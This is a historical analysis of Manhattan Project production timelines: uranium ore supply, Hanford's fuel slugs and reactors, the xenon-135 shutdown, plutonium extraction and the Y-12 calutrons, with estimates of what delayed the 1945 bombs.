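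It is unclear why Groves's date for the first uranium bomb proved accurate. He gave it to Marshall in the summer of 1944, when none of the big plants was working properly, so he cannot simply have extrapolated from steady production. He may have allowed a generous margin, or he may have shifted people and money to meet the date. His forecasts for later uranium bombs suggest caution. He promised one or two more by the end of 1945, and in April he still expected only the second "before the end of the year". By the end of 1945 the plants had shipped enough uranium for four bombs in all, even though the war had ended.

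His implosion forecasts were less stable. In the April briefing he gave up hope of an implosion bomb in late spring because of "scientific difficulties which we have not as yet been able to solve", which also meant that each bomb would need more material. A design problem could therefore cause a plutonium shortage even if Hanford's output did not change. According to Gosling, Los Alamos had scheduled the test for 4 July, and it took place twelve days late. The first implosion bomb was still dropped about two weeks earlier than Groves had predicted in April.

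### The third bomb and the ones after it

After Trinity, the forecasts shifted from when the first bomb would be ready to how quickly more could be supplied. In *Plan of Operations*, on 24 July, Groves (1945) expected the third bomb for use against Japan, the second of the implosion type, to be ready on 24 August. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacture. The last components would leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, and the bomb would be ready for use in the first good weather after 17 or 18 August.

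Marshall wrote back on the same sheet that nobody was to drop the third bomb without the president's express authority. President Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop (Wellerstein, 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*). Three days later, General John Hull, who worked on plans for the Pacific, telephoned Groves's assistant, Colonel L. E. Seeman, to ask how many bombs to expect. Seeman told him to count on about three a month, with a possible total of seven by the end of October. Wellerstein (2012) published the transcript in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)* and gives 23 August as the date then expected for the third bomb, several days later than the date in Groves's memo. Japan surrendered the day after the call.

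Plutonium supply comes closest to explaining the date of this third bomb. Three cores needed about 18.5 kg, and Los Alamos had received 18.7 kg by about 1 August. The design had already worked at Trinity, so no physics problem stood in the way. Los Alamos then had less than two weeks to make and check the core before the planned shipment. The four days that Groves gained came from a step that could not have started much earlier.

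Seeman's estimate also fits the production figures. By the end of October, Hanford had separated enough plutonium for ten bombs, including the two used at Trinity and Nagasaki. That left enough for eight, one more than the seven he estimated.

Groves's own forecast of 30 July was more ambitious, with three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, or 18 to 20 in four months. The plutonium that Hanford separated by the end of December would have covered only about 13 of these, after allowing for Trinity, Nagasaki and the August bomb. Groves meant to make up the difference with enriched uranium, used in implosion bombs either alone or combined with plutonium in a single core. He also warned Marshall that running Hanford faster would create more plutonium-240, which might weaken the blast. Dividing kilograms by 6.2 to count bombs therefore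 makes late 1945 look slightly better than it would have been.

In September the army's air staff asked how many bombs the country needed. Its study, which survives with Groves's reply in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946* (1945), listed 66 Soviet cities and allowed for bombs that would miss or never arrive. It set a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal stock of 466. Groves thought both numbers excessive, partly because a bomb could put a city out of action without destroying all of it. The study did not estimate output, and it noted that the country had no approved production programme. At 20 kg of plutonium a month, roughly Hanford's best rate that autumn, the minimum stock would have taken more than three years to build from plutonium.

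## Uranium ore, pure graphite and metal, and the fuel-slug failures

Output figures show when fissile material left the plants but not what had delayed it. The contractors and army officers who ran the plants left histories that trace individual delays from week to week. These are good evidence of what broke, when, and what the engineers tried next, but weaker evidence of how much each failure mattered. Most of the writers were describing their own organisation's work, and all of them knew that the bomb had succeeded and which attempted solutions had worked.

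Uranium for the Hanford piles was mined, refined, made into metal, and sealed in aluminium before loading. Of these steps, mining caused the least trouble.

### Ore that was already above ground

In 1942 the project planned to acquire about 1,500 tonnes of uranium oxide by mid-1944. By the end of 1946 it had acquired more than 9,000 tonnes.

| Source | Oxide acquired by end of 1946 | Share | Oxide content of the ore |
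|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,300 tonnes | 68% | about 65% in the best ore |
| Colorado Plateau | 1,200 tonnes | 13% | 0.25% |
| Canada | 1,000 tonnes | 11% | 1% |
| Captured in Europe | 440 tonnes | 5% | – |
| Bought on the market | 240 tonnes | 3% | – |

The Congo ore came from a single mine, Shinkolobwe, when most mine operators considered 0.03% oxide a good ore. The Belgian company Union Minière had worked the mine for radium and closed it in 1937 because it had thirty years' supply in stock. In 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, feared that Germany would seize the stock and shipped about 1,140 tonnes of it to New York. According to the National Park Service, he also hoped for a higher bidder, but the ore sat in a Staten Island warehouse for more than two years.

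American officials could have bought Sengier's ore on Staten Island at any time. When some of them met him in March 1942 to discuss metals, they asked about cobalt rather than uranium. In July the committee then directing the bomb programme saw no immediate need for more than the 60 US tons of ore it had ordered from Canada. A month later it learned that a dealer wanted to export 500 tons of Sengier's ore to the Canadian refinery, and realised that its order might be filled with ore from Staten Island rather than the Arctic. On 18 September, the day after Groves's appointment, Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols called on Sengier. They agreed in eight sentences on a legal pad that the United States would buy the New York ore and have first claim on another 3,000 US tons in the Congo.

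By a rough calculation, the ore in the Staten Island warehouse held about enough uranium for all three explosions of 1945. If the ore was 65% oxide, it contained about 630 tonnes of uranium. Filling the three Hanford piles took about 545 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb needed roughly 8 to 12 tonnes if the enrichment plants left between 0.1% and 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, and the plutonium for Trinity and Nagasaki required about 50 tonnes of irradiated uranium if each ton yielded the 250 grams that Hanford's designers hoped for. These add up to a little over 600 tonnes. The real requirement was higher, because machining turned much of the metal into scrap, the enrichment plants had to be filled with uranium, and X-10 needed its own fuel. But ships also brought about 410 tonnes of ore a month from the Congo between December 1942 and May 1943, faster than the refineries could process it, so the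 army had to store the surplus. The refineries had more ore than they could use even after a submarine sank one shipment and an accident destroyed another.

Ore therefore did not delay the bombs of 1945. Without Sengier's Congo ore, the project could probably still have made them, but later. The National Park Service suggests that it arguably could not have made them at all, but other sources supplied about 2,900 tonnes of oxide by the end of 1946, around four times the minimum requirement. Part of that arrived after the war, however. The Canadian mine had closed in 1940, so miners had to pump out the water and replace rotten timbers, and boats could carry the ore out only between July and October.

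The ore was ready because others had developed the mine and dug the ore years earlier for its radium. When Groves tried to reopen Shinkolobwe in late 1943, Sengier estimated that it would take 18 to 20 months. By that estimate, if Nichols had found a flooded mine and no stockpile in September 1942, ore would have started to arrive in spring 1944, only a few months before the first Hanford pile was due to need finished fuel. The Soviet project had no such stockpile and had to wait for uranium.

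By the same estimate, ore from the reopened mine could hardly have affected the bombs of 1945. The United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium abroad, with Groves as chairman. That September the two governments agreed with Belgium to buy ore and to control the Congo's supply for ten more years. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves wanted to supply the project and to keep uranium from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. In his April briefing on the bomb, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) gave another reason, that he did not want the war to end with North American ore practically used up. These aims explain why the project bought six times as much oxide as it had planned.

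### Why traces of impurity matter

The Hanford designers had been short of pure uranium metal, which is a different problem from a shortage of ore. A pile that burns natural uranium has very few neutrons to spare. As Reed explains, a slow neutron is over 200 times as likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. But natural uranium contains about 140 uranium-238 nuclei for each uranium-235 nucleus, so only about 200 of every 340 slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs cause a fission. At about 2.4 neutrons per fission, these fissions release 480 neutrons, or 1.4 for each neutron absorbed. The true figure is nearer 1.3, because uranium-235 sometimes absorbs a neutron without splitting. One neutron has to continue the chain, and the remaining 0.3 has to cover every loss in the pile, including neutrons that escape, that uranium-238 captures before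 they have slowed down, or that the graphite absorbs.

Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but boron absorbs them about 200,000 times as readily, atom for atom, so one gram of boron in a tonne of graphite increases the graphite's absorption by about a quarter. Manufacturers had never had a reason to care about boron, and ordinary commercial graphite contained some from the coke used to make it. Once chemists had traced the source, two American firms, National Carbon and Speer Carbon, changed their materials and produced graphite that absorbed about 20% fewer neutrons than the standard product. After the time spent tracing the boron, the firms still needed time to make the hundreds of tonnes of graphite for each pile, but they could do so with their existing furnaces.

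In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe concluded from measurements in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to work as a moderator. Reed calls this an experimental error, and the usual explanation is that impurities in Bothe's graphite absorbed the neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had measured purer graphite the year before and found it suitable, but they kept the result secret, so German physicists could not compare the two. The German project turned to heavy water, which was very hard to obtain. It built about 20 experimental piles during the war, and none sustained a chain reaction.

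The faulty measurement had thus created a shortage of material, but it is less clear how far this set Germany back. In December 1941 the German army, under strain from the war in Russia, decided to cut the project's funding sharply and return the project to a civilian research council. A correct measurement might have given Germany a working pile, but the project would still have lacked the money for a plant like Hanford.

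Uranium had to be free of neutron absorbers too, and traces of some rare-earth elements were especially harmful. The Canadian refiner found that raising its oxide from 97% to 99% purity took repeated slow washes, so it settled for 97% and left further purification to Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St Louis. By July 1942 Mallinckrodt was purifying a ton of oxide a day. At that rate it would have needed seven or eight months to supply one Hanford pile and nearly two years to supply all three, so the project had to add refining capacity.

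Turning the oxide into metal was harder. Frank Foote, a metallurgist who joined the project in August 1942, recalled in a Voices of the Manhattan Project interview that he could read everything known about uranium metallurgy in about half an hour. The standard handbook gave uranium's melting point as about 1,700 °C, but the true figure is about 1,130 °C. That autumn Fermi had to build his first pile mostly from oxide, using about 37 tonnes of it and less than 6 tonnes of metal. His smaller test piles had already indicated by summer that a large enough pile would work, so much of the wait until December was for pure material. Iowa State College developed a better process for making the metal, which became available in 1943.

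Once the metal existed, other firms had to learn to shape it. DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), a history of the work on slugs, describes uranium as having been little more than a laboratory curiosity that nobody had handled except in grams. At first the Chicago laboratory limited each stack of stored uranium to five tons for fear of starting a chain reaction, until a test showed that there was no danger. Metal shavings caught fire by themselves, and small amounts of water made them burn faster. The manufacturers had no fairly reliable way to control these fires until the end of August 1943. Each of these problems appeared only after work with the metal in bulk had begun, and none took long to solve.

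### What the aluminium can had to do

River water cooled the tens of thousands of uranium slugs in each Hanford pile. The aluminium can around each slug kept the water from corroding the uranium, kept radioactive fission products out of the river, and carried the slug's heat to the water. At 250 megawatts, the 48,000 slugs that planners expected the first pile to need would each produce about 5 kilowatts on average. Even a thin gap between the uranium and the can would block some of that heat, and the slug could overheat, swell and jam its tube. DuPont had warned that losing 15 critically placed tubes might stop a pile, so 15 bad slugs, one in each of those tubes, could be enough.

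The small X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge offered little guidance for Hanford's fuel slugs. It was air-cooled and designed for one megawatt, so each slug produced only tens of watts and needed no metal bond with its can. Dale Babcock, a DuPont engineer, said in a Voices of the Manhattan Project interview that X-10 would have been a reasonable pilot plant if Hanford had used helium cooling, as first planned. After DuPont chose water, the problems were too different.

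Even the simpler slugs for X-10 gave trouble. The aluminium company Alcoa began canning them in June 1943, and its first leak test indicated that about 97% of the seals were tight, so work on improving the weld stopped. A stricter test that autumn showed that about half of the slugs leaked, and by then Alcoa had lost months in which it could have improved the weld.

The Hanford slugs needed a continuous layer of metal joining the uranium to the can. According to the Hanford volume of the project's official history (Manhattan District, 1946), all available technical staff at Hanford and under the Chicago laboratory worked on this from the summer of 1943 to the summer of 1944, and made "only meager progress" for many months. Part of the delay came from work on a slug in two cans joined by solder, which the engineers favoured in October 1943. It did poorly in corrosion tests, and in January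 1944 DuPont stopped developing it in favour of a single can with a different bonding metal.

The new method failed in several ways. The bonding metal had to be molten when the slug went into the can, at a temperature that could also damage the thin aluminium. The hot press that pushed the parts together spoiled many cans, and the weld that closed the can was unreliable. In February, only about 65% of even the slugs that Alcoa was welding on a production scale passed. Since a slug had to survive every step, the losses multiplied. By mid-April, tests showed that fewer than 20% of the slugs were acceptable.

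At the end of that month DuPont's engineers judged that no method could produce enough slugs for the first pile by 1 July unless they lowered the acceptance standard. With a lower standard, the new method could produce 50,000 by then. They admitted that the standard rested almost entirely on theory and calculation and might be significantly wrong, since nobody had run a slug in a water-cooled pile at such power. The shortage therefore came partly from this uncertainty, because some of the rejected slugs might have worked and the only way to find out was to risk the pile.

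### The reserve slugs and the end of the shortage

On 2 May 1944 DuPont ordered 48,000 unbonded Hanford-sized slugs, made by the methods it had used for Oak Ridge. Outside firms did the work so that the team at Hanford could keep working on the bonded slug. By late July the main difficulties with the bonded slug were over, and DuPont cancelled the rest of the order after the firms had canned about 37,000. In August it still agreed to equip Hanford for two other canning methods in case they were needed. Smyth judged that a large percentage of the results from plutonium research between late 1942 and late 1944 would never serve their original purpose. The reserve slugs were similarly wasted, but they were cheap. Alcoa had canned about 120,000 slugs for Oak Ridge for roughly $124,000, not counting the uranium, while Hanford as a whole cost $390 million.

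By the Manhattan District's account, Hanford had enough bonded slugs to fill the first pile by the middle of September 1944, shortly before the pile started up on 27 September. That same month, workers stopped using a press to can the slugs and began putting each one into its can by hand, beneath the surface of the molten bonding metal. In an oral history published by the Nuclear Museum, one of the men who worked out this method said that he and a colleague had decided one evening that uneven heating was spoiling the slugs, and that working under the surface would heat every part alike. Their first attempt burned a hole in the can, but the next ones looked good.

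The official dates suggest that the crisis ended more gradually than his account of a single evening implies. If this was the change that Hanford adopted in September, it came after most of the first pile's slugs had been made. It made production faster and more uniform, and the plant made the slugs for the other two piles without serious difficulty.

Nearly all the time spent on the bonded slug went to learning how to make it. Outside firms filling the reserve order canned 37,000 slugs in about twelve weeks using a method they already understood, so a full set of 48,000 would have taken about four months. The bonded slug took about fifteen months from the start of serious work to a full load for the first pile. If workers had known the right method in June 1943, they could probably have finished that load nearly a year sooner, provided that enough uranium metal was ready by then.

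Earlier slugs alone would have gained a couple of weeks at most, because the slugs and the pile were finished within about two weeks of each other. Had the pile been ready in late July, the unbonded slugs would have filled about three-quarters of the 1,500 tubes in the original plan. The operators could have started the pile with those, but only at well below full power.

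## From the first reactor to Hanford, and the chemistry of extracting plutonium

DuPont designed the first Hanford pile to produce 250 megawatts of heat, more than a million times as much as Fermi's first pile produced at its peak. The largest pile between them, X-10 at Oak Ridge, was designed for one megawatt and started up only after DuPont had begun building at Hanford. The engineers had to design the big piles mostly from theory and tests of single parts, and they could not find out what they had missed until the first one ran in September 1944.

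### From 200 watts to 250 megawatts

| Pile | Start of operation | Cooling | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-1, Chicago | 2 December 1942 | None | Half a watt, briefly 200 watts |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | 4 November 1943 | Air | 0.5 megawatts within a week, 4 megawatts by July 1944 |
| B, Hanford | 26 September 1944 | River water | 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945 |
| D, Hanford | 17 December 1944 | River water | 250 megawatts on 11 February 1945 |
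| F, Hanford | 25 February 1945 | River water | 250 megawatts on 8 March 1945 |

The dates for the first two piles come from Reed, and those for Hanford from the operations volume of the Manhattan District's official history (1946).

Before building Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), Fermi's group tested nearly 30 smaller piles, none large enough to sustain a reaction. From each one the group estimated *k*, the ratio of neutrons in one generation of fissions to neutrons in the previous one, for a pile so large that none escaped. A self-sustaining reaction requires a *k* greater than 1. The estimates rose from about 0.87 in the spring of 1942 to about 1.04 that autumn as the materials improved. The physicist Eugene Wigner wanted to know how much water cooling would lower *k*, so one test pile had paraffin wax inside its uranium. Paraffin, like water, contains a lot of hydrogen, which absorbs neutrons.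 It lowered *k* by 1.9%, about half the margin of a pile with a *k* of 1.04, so water cooling looked possible, but with little room to spare.

CP-1 showed that a chain reaction would run and that operators could control it. It had no cooling or shielding, so it could not run at high power. In early 1943 the group took it apart and rebuilt it in three weeks outside Chicago, behind five feet of concrete. There they used it to measure how strongly materials absorb neutrons, test shielding and train operators.

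CP-1 would have made a poor source of plutonium even at high power, because its uranium lay buried in the graphite. X-10 had 1,248 channels through the graphite from front to back, so workers could push new slugs in at the front and irradiated ones out at the back. Hanford used the same arrangement. X-10's fans limited its power until larger fans and better slugs raised it to 4 megawatts. X-10 produced a little over 320 grams of plutonium before production there ended in January 1945. One Hanford pile at full power could make that much in a day and a half.

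DuPont could learn little from X-10 about cooling a pile with water. According to the Manhattan District's volume on Hanford's design (1946), DuPont first chose helium because it expected to complete that design soonest. It gave up helium in early 1943, partly because the gas might leak at high pressure and large blowers were hard to get quickly. The project lacked heavy water for another design, and a pile cooled by molten bismuth posed harder technical problems. A pile fuelled with enriched uranium would have needed about 40 pounds of extra uranium-235 or plutonium, which nobody had. Water from the Columbia River was plentiful and cold. When DuPont switched to water, there was no time left to build another pilot plant, as the Nuclear Museum notes.

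The engineers tested the parts separately instead. A laboratory at Hanford ran river water past aluminium to study corrosion, and found that a film forming on the metal was the greater problem. When the film raised the pressure needed to push water through the B pile, the operators already knew how to scour it off with a fine abrasive earth added to the cooling water, and they did so in January 1945. The engineers also used a small test pile, which started up at Hanford in the spring of 1944, to check the graphite, uranium and tubes before they went into the large piles. These tests could not show what would happen inside a pile at high power.

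### The shutdown of 27 September 1944

Operators began loading the B pile on 13 September. Two days later, with 400 tubes full and no water in the pile, it sustained a chain reaction. With water, it needed about 840 tubes. They stopped loading at 901 and began running the pile at very low power late on 26 September. At 1:40 the next morning they raised it to 9 megawatts, more than any pile had produced before. Gosling writes that it ran without incident until about three o'clock. Then it gradually lost power and shut itself down, and after a pause it started up again.

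A leak or a mechanical fault would not normally repair itself after a few hours, but a radioactive substance that absorbed neutrons and then decayed would produce this pattern. The physicist John Wheeler had worried about such a substance while the pile was still being designed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist who had worked with Wheeler, recalled the earlier calculation that a fission product could stop the pile only if its neutron absorption exceeded about 150,000 barns, the standard unit for this. The highest value then known was about 50,000. After the shutdown, Wheeler picked three pairs of decay products, and three teams worked out how each pair would behave. The cause was xenon-135, at about 3.5 million barns.

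About 6% of fissions lead to xenon-135. Most of it forms through the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of between six and seven hours, so the xenon builds up slowly after the power rises. A xenon nucleus then either decays, with a half-life of 9.4 hours, or absorbs a neutron and becomes harmless. If *a* is the rate at which xenon nuclei absorb neutrons and *d* the rate at which they decay, the loss is:

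*neutrons lost per 100 fissions = 6.4 × a / (a + d)*

Xenon decays at a fixed rate *d* of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per second, but the rate *a* at which it absorbs neutrons rises with the pile's power. In a full Hanford pile at 250 megawatts, *a* is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second, so roughly a third of the xenon absorbs a neutron. This removes about 2 of the roughly 240 neutrons that 100 fissions release, or nearly 1%, in a pile with a surplus of only a few per cent. At 9 megawatts the loss was only about 0.1%, but with 901 tubes the pile was barely larger than the minimum size needed to run.

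By the same formula, X-10 at Oak Ridge lost 0.05% at most at its design power, and its operators did not notice. Xenon stopped the Hanford pile, but the Manhattan District argues that if it had absorbed neutrons even more strongly, the experimental piles would probably have revealed the effect and the designers could have allowed for it.

The cure was more uranium. Each additional tube of slugs increased the supply of neutrons, and the steady power rose with it:

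| Tubes filled | Steady power |
|---|---|
| 901 | 3 megawatts or less |
| 1,003 | 17 megawatts |
| 1,128 | 30 megawatts |
| 1,300 | 60 megawatts |
| 1,500 | 90 megawatts |
| 2,004 | 250 megawatts, after five weeks |

The physicists predicted 216 megawatts with every tube full, and more once the neutrons had turned boron and other impurities into elements that absorbed fewer neutrons and the pile had bred some plutonium, which would also fission. The operators filled the last tube on 28 December. They had held back the last 500 until they had filled the D pile without water and checked that its safety rods could keep it shut down. A full pile with no xenon in it has far more neutrons to spare than one in steady operation, so start-up is the most dangerous moment. DuPont had provided nine control rods, although in theory about three were enough, and the extra rods turned out to be essential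 too.

### The spare tubes and what they saved

The Chicago physicists had calculated that 1,500 tubes would be enough, but DuPont built the piles with 2,004. Accounts differ on who deserves credit. Babcock said that he and George Graves, a senior DuPont engineer, told the company's manufacturing director that the pile would probably fall short of 250 megawatts. They proposed more tubes and more uranium in each, just as the shield blocks that the tubes passed through were ready to leave for Hanford. He thought the delay acceptable. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* also credits Graves. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004), written by a participant in the project, credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and, following normal practice in chemical engineering, insisted on a margin of one third.

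The motive, like the credit, is unclear. According to a Hanford technical report, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, the designers had expected that some fission product might absorb many neutrons and had allowed for it without knowing which. That fits Wheeler's worry, while Bankoff describes a routine allowance for error. Both could be true, and in either case DuPont had prepared for trouble in general rather than for xenon. Gosling writes that some scientists had complained about the company's caution. Some of it was unnecessary, since Hanford did not need its plants for removing minerals and dissolved gases from the cooling water and used only two of its three extraction plants for production.

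Bankoff overstates the case in suggesting that, without the spare tubes, the pile might have been inoperable and the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. The B pile ran at a steady 90 megawatts with 1,500 tubes for most of November 1944, so three piles of the original design would have made about 7 kg of plutonium a month instead of 20. The uranium bomb also did not depend on Hanford.

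The delay to the first plutonium bombs can be estimated roughly. At 90 megawatts over 1,500 tubes, each tube produces 48% as much heat as at 250 megawatts over 2,004, so each ton of uranium would have left the pile with about half as much plutonium. If the chemists had processed the same tonnage as they did, Hanford's cumulative output would have been 48% of what it was. If they had processed a quarter less, in proportion to the smaller piles, it would have been 36%. Applied to Wellerstein's production figures, these percentages put the plutonium for a first bomb between about 25 June and 17 July instead of 21 May, and for a second between about 14 August and 4 September instead of 22 June. On these figures the project could not have both tested a plutonium bomb and dropped one on 9 August. The estimate ignores anything the engineers might have done to raise the power, so the true delay might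 have been shorter.

### Extracting plutonium

Chemists had to extract the plutonium from the uranium irradiated in the piles before it could be used in a bomb. When the project committed itself to a plutonium bomb, they had only micrograms to work with, and a production plant would have to handle kilograms, a billion times more. At X-10, chemists isolated their first 1.5 milligrams in December 1943. *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021) dates the first piece of plutonium metal large enough to see without magnification to March 1944.

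Measurements on small samples of plutonium metal gave densities from 13 to more than 22 grams per cubic centimetre, and only larger pieces made it clear that the metal takes several solid forms. The chemistry of extraction depended much less on sample size, so DuPont could design the Hanford plants while the chemists were still working with tiny amounts.

The designers considered four methods and chose precipitation. Chemists dissolve the uranium, then form a solid that carries the plutonium out of the solution and leaves nearly all the uranium behind. Repeating the operation removes the fission products. Precipitation could work in batches in simple tanks, an advantage in a building that nobody could enter, but it was inefficient and sent the uranium to waste tanks. By 1946 a group at Hanford was studying an alternative that promised better yields and easier recovery of the uranium.

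Each ton of irradiated uranium contained at most 250 to 300 grams of plutonium. It also contained fission products so radioactive that, according to Martz and colleagues, the chemists had to reduce them to less than one part in ten million of their original amount. DuPont put the process in long concrete buildings called canyons, where operators worked by remote control from behind thick walls. Even repairs had to be done remotely, so a leaking joint could have stopped the plant.

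Before any radioactive uranium arrived, the operators ran water through the equipment, then the chemicals, then ordinary uranium, and then uranium with a trace of radioactivity. They also used 98 irradiated slugs from X-10. During these trials, the plastic gaskets in the pipe joints deformed under the remote-controlled wrenches. The engineers replaced them with asbestos gaskets, which had already worked at Oak Ridge.

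The first irradiated slugs left the B pile on 28 November 1944. (Gosling says Christmas Day, which is closer to when the chemical plant began dissolving them.) They contained 8.3 tons of uranium and, by calculation, about 196 grams of plutonium, or 24 grams a ton. The chemical plant's early yield was 74%. Measured losses accounted for about 13% of the plutonium, and the rest was either stuck in the equipment or an error in the analysis. At X-10 the yield eventually passed 90%. DuPont handed over the first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945, 66 days after the slugs had left the pile, and the army passed it to Los Alamos three days later. A second extraction plant started up in April.

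The plan had allowed two months for the slugs to lose radioactivity, but until December 1945 the operators waited only 35 days. The shorter wait saved time on each batch but released more radioactivity. The operators then lengthened it to 60 days because radioactive iodine had turned up on sagebrush as far as 80 miles away.

### Why output lagged behind the piles

All three piles first ran together at 250 megawatts on 28 March 1945. At the Manhattan District's figure of 0.91 grams per megawatt-day, they could have made about 64 kg of plutonium by the end of June. But by then Hanford had separated less than 14 kg in total, and most of the rest was still inside the piles.

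If operators discharge slugs once they contain about 180 grams of plutonium per ton, the slugs in a pile range from fresh to nearly ready and average 90 grams per ton. With every tube full, the three piles held about 800 tons of slugs, and so about 70 kg of plutonium. The piles had to make this much, three and a half months' output, before Hanford could deliver plutonium as fast as it produced it. Cooling and extraction added about two more months. Hanford first separated 20 kg in a month in October, about when this arithmetic would predict.

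Discharging slugs early would have produced the first kilograms sooner but made more work for the chemists. In the summer of 1944 the planners studied a programme to make 2 kg as quickly as possible, but by August they had dropped it in favour of the largest output over a longer period.

### Plutonium-240

In the spring and summer of 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group at Los Alamos found that plutonium from X-10 split without being struck by a neutron far more often than earlier samples made in particle accelerators. This unwelcome finding was X-10's most important result. The extra splitting came from plutonium-240, which forms when a plutonium-239 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting. It becomes common only when plutonium is exposed to many neutrons for a long time, so the accelerator samples contained hardly any.

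Plutonium-240 emits 920 neutrons per second per gram, according to Hayes. A kilogram of plutonium containing only 1% plutonium-240 therefore emits about 9,000 neutrons per second, too many for a gun-type bomb. Hanford's plutonium would contain more plutonium-240, because its uranium slugs were to be exposed to more neutrons for longer. Separating plutonium-240 from plutonium-239 would have required another enrichment plant, and the two isotopes differ even less in mass than uranium-235 and uranium-238. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944 and turned to implosion.

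The discovery made purification easier. Light elements mixed with plutonium also release neutrons, so for the gun the chemists had been trying to reduce each of them to a few parts in ten million, and by July 1944 they had almost succeeded. Implosion did not require such purity, so much of that work had been unnecessary. Plutonium-240 still limited Hanford. In 1946 Los Alamos refused plutonium from uranium that contained more than 200 grams of plutonium per tonne.

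### Build time and learning time

| Step | Duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a coolant and preparing the site and the design | January to October 1943 | Both |
| Building the B pile | 11 months, to September 1944 | Build |
| Raising the B pile to full power | 131 days | Mostly learning |
| Cooling and extracting the first plutonium | 66 days | Mostly build |
| Accumulating plutonium for two bombs | February to late June 1945 | Build, lengthened by the xenon |

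The 11-month figure comes from Gerber (1995). Raising the power is the easiest step to classify because the project did it three times. The B pile took 131 days from start-up to full power, the D pile 56 and the F pile 11. If the operators had known about xenon in September 1944 and had had enough slugs to fill every tube, the B pile might have reached full power up to four months sooner. In November alone, running at 90 megawatts instead of 250 reduced plutonium output by more than 4 kg. The first bomb was delayed by less than the B pile was, since even at full power the slugs would have needed weeks in the pile and then weeks of cooling.

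The first row is harder to classify. DuPont began with a helium-cooled pile design and dropped it within months, and that time counts as learning. But workers also had to clear the land and build a camp and railways, which would have taken just as long if DuPont had known the right design from the start. Much of the other learning did not lengthen the schedule because it happened during construction. To allow this overlap, DuPont built spare capacity, some of which it never used.

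Los Alamos could not discover the plutonium-240 problem until it had plutonium from X-10, which took about seven months to build and several more to produce enough. If the physicists had known about the problem in advance, Los Alamos could have started full-scale work on implosion many months earlier, but Hanford would not have produced any more plutonium.

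## The calutrons at Y-12

Nearly all the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, before couriers took it to Los Alamos. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley designed the plant's machines, which Lawrence named calutrons after the University of California.

### How a calutron works

A calutron is a vacuum tank between the poles of a magnet. Inside it, an electric arc knocks electrons off atoms in the vapour of a uranium salt, which turns them into positively charged ions, and a high voltage pulls the ions through a slit as a beam. The magnetic field bends the beam into a circle. Every ion has gained the same energy, so the radius of its path is proportional to the square root of its mass, and the square root of 238/235 is 1.0064. The Alpha calutrons, which did the first stage of enrichment, bent the beam to a radius of 48 inches (1.2 metres).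 After half a turn, the two isotopes were this far apart:

*2 × 48 × 0.0064 = 0.6 inches*

Berkeley Lab's *The Calutron* gives the same spacing for the slots that collected them.

Each ion carries one unit of charge, so the beam current is proportional to the number of atoms passing each second. One ampere carries about 213 grams of uranium a day, of which 1.5 grams is uranium-235. Smyth's chapter on the method, available as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, gives an equivalent figure of a microgram of uranium-235 per microampere in a 16-hour day. To collect the planned 100 grams a day, Y-12 would need about 66 amperes, with no interruptions and every ion landing in the right pocket.

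Most physicists in 1941 doubted that anyone could raise the current enough, because ions of the same charge repel one another and spread the beam. By the usual calculation, a thousand machines running continuously would have taken more than five years to collect one kilogram. But the beam also knocks electrons off traces of gas in the tank, and these electrons stay trapped in the beam and cancel its charge. Lawrence had guessed this from watching the beams in his particle accelerators, and by December 1941 he had a uranium beam strong enough to convince him. The later Alpha machines carried about 400 times the current the calculation allowed.

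Some uranium-238 ions struck molecules of the gas, lost energy and fell into the pocket meant for uranium-235. Uranium-238 is so much more common that even a few of these ions diluted the product badly. Designers could sharpen the separation, but Smyth reports that doing the whole job in one pass would have made the output impracticably small, so they settled for two stages. The Alpha machines enriched natural uranium to about 15% uranium-235, and the Beta machines, half the size, enriched that product to bomb grade. Each stage multiplied the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a little over 20.

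Calutrons also worked in batches. A good run in one of the later Alpha machines lasted seven to ten days. In a week, each beam delivered about 130 grams of uranium-238 to its pocket, so it could have collected only about one gram of uranium-235. After each run, operators had to shut down the tank, remove the sources and collectors, and send them to the chemists.

Most of the uranium in a charge never reached a collector and formed a crust on the inside of the tank. This was tolerable in an Alpha machine, which was fed natural uranium, but the feed for a Beta machine was the product of many Alpha runs, so the chemists had to recover what was left in the tank. According to Berkeley Lab, they were still having trouble with this in June 1944, and only 4 or 5% of the uranium-235 in the feed ended up in the output. They could put the rest through again, but they lost some each time. If the collectors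 catch 5% on each pass and the chemists lose 5% of the remainder, only about half of the uranium-235 becomes product. If the collectors catch 10%, which the plant achieved by January 1945, the share rises to about 70%, and each run yields twice as much.

### A method chosen for speed

When the project's leaders had to choose among methods in September 1942, neither gaseous diffusion nor the centrifuge had produced an appreciable amount of enriched uranium, and both needed hundreds of stages. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, but Lawrence's machines had already separated milligrams. Smyth remarks that if one unit could separate 10 milligrams a day, 100 million units could separate a ton, so the only open questions were cost and time. The method "looked very expensive, but it also looked certain and relatively quick". A calutron plant could also start operating with its first few tanks,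 and engineers could improve later tanks while operators ran the earlier ones.
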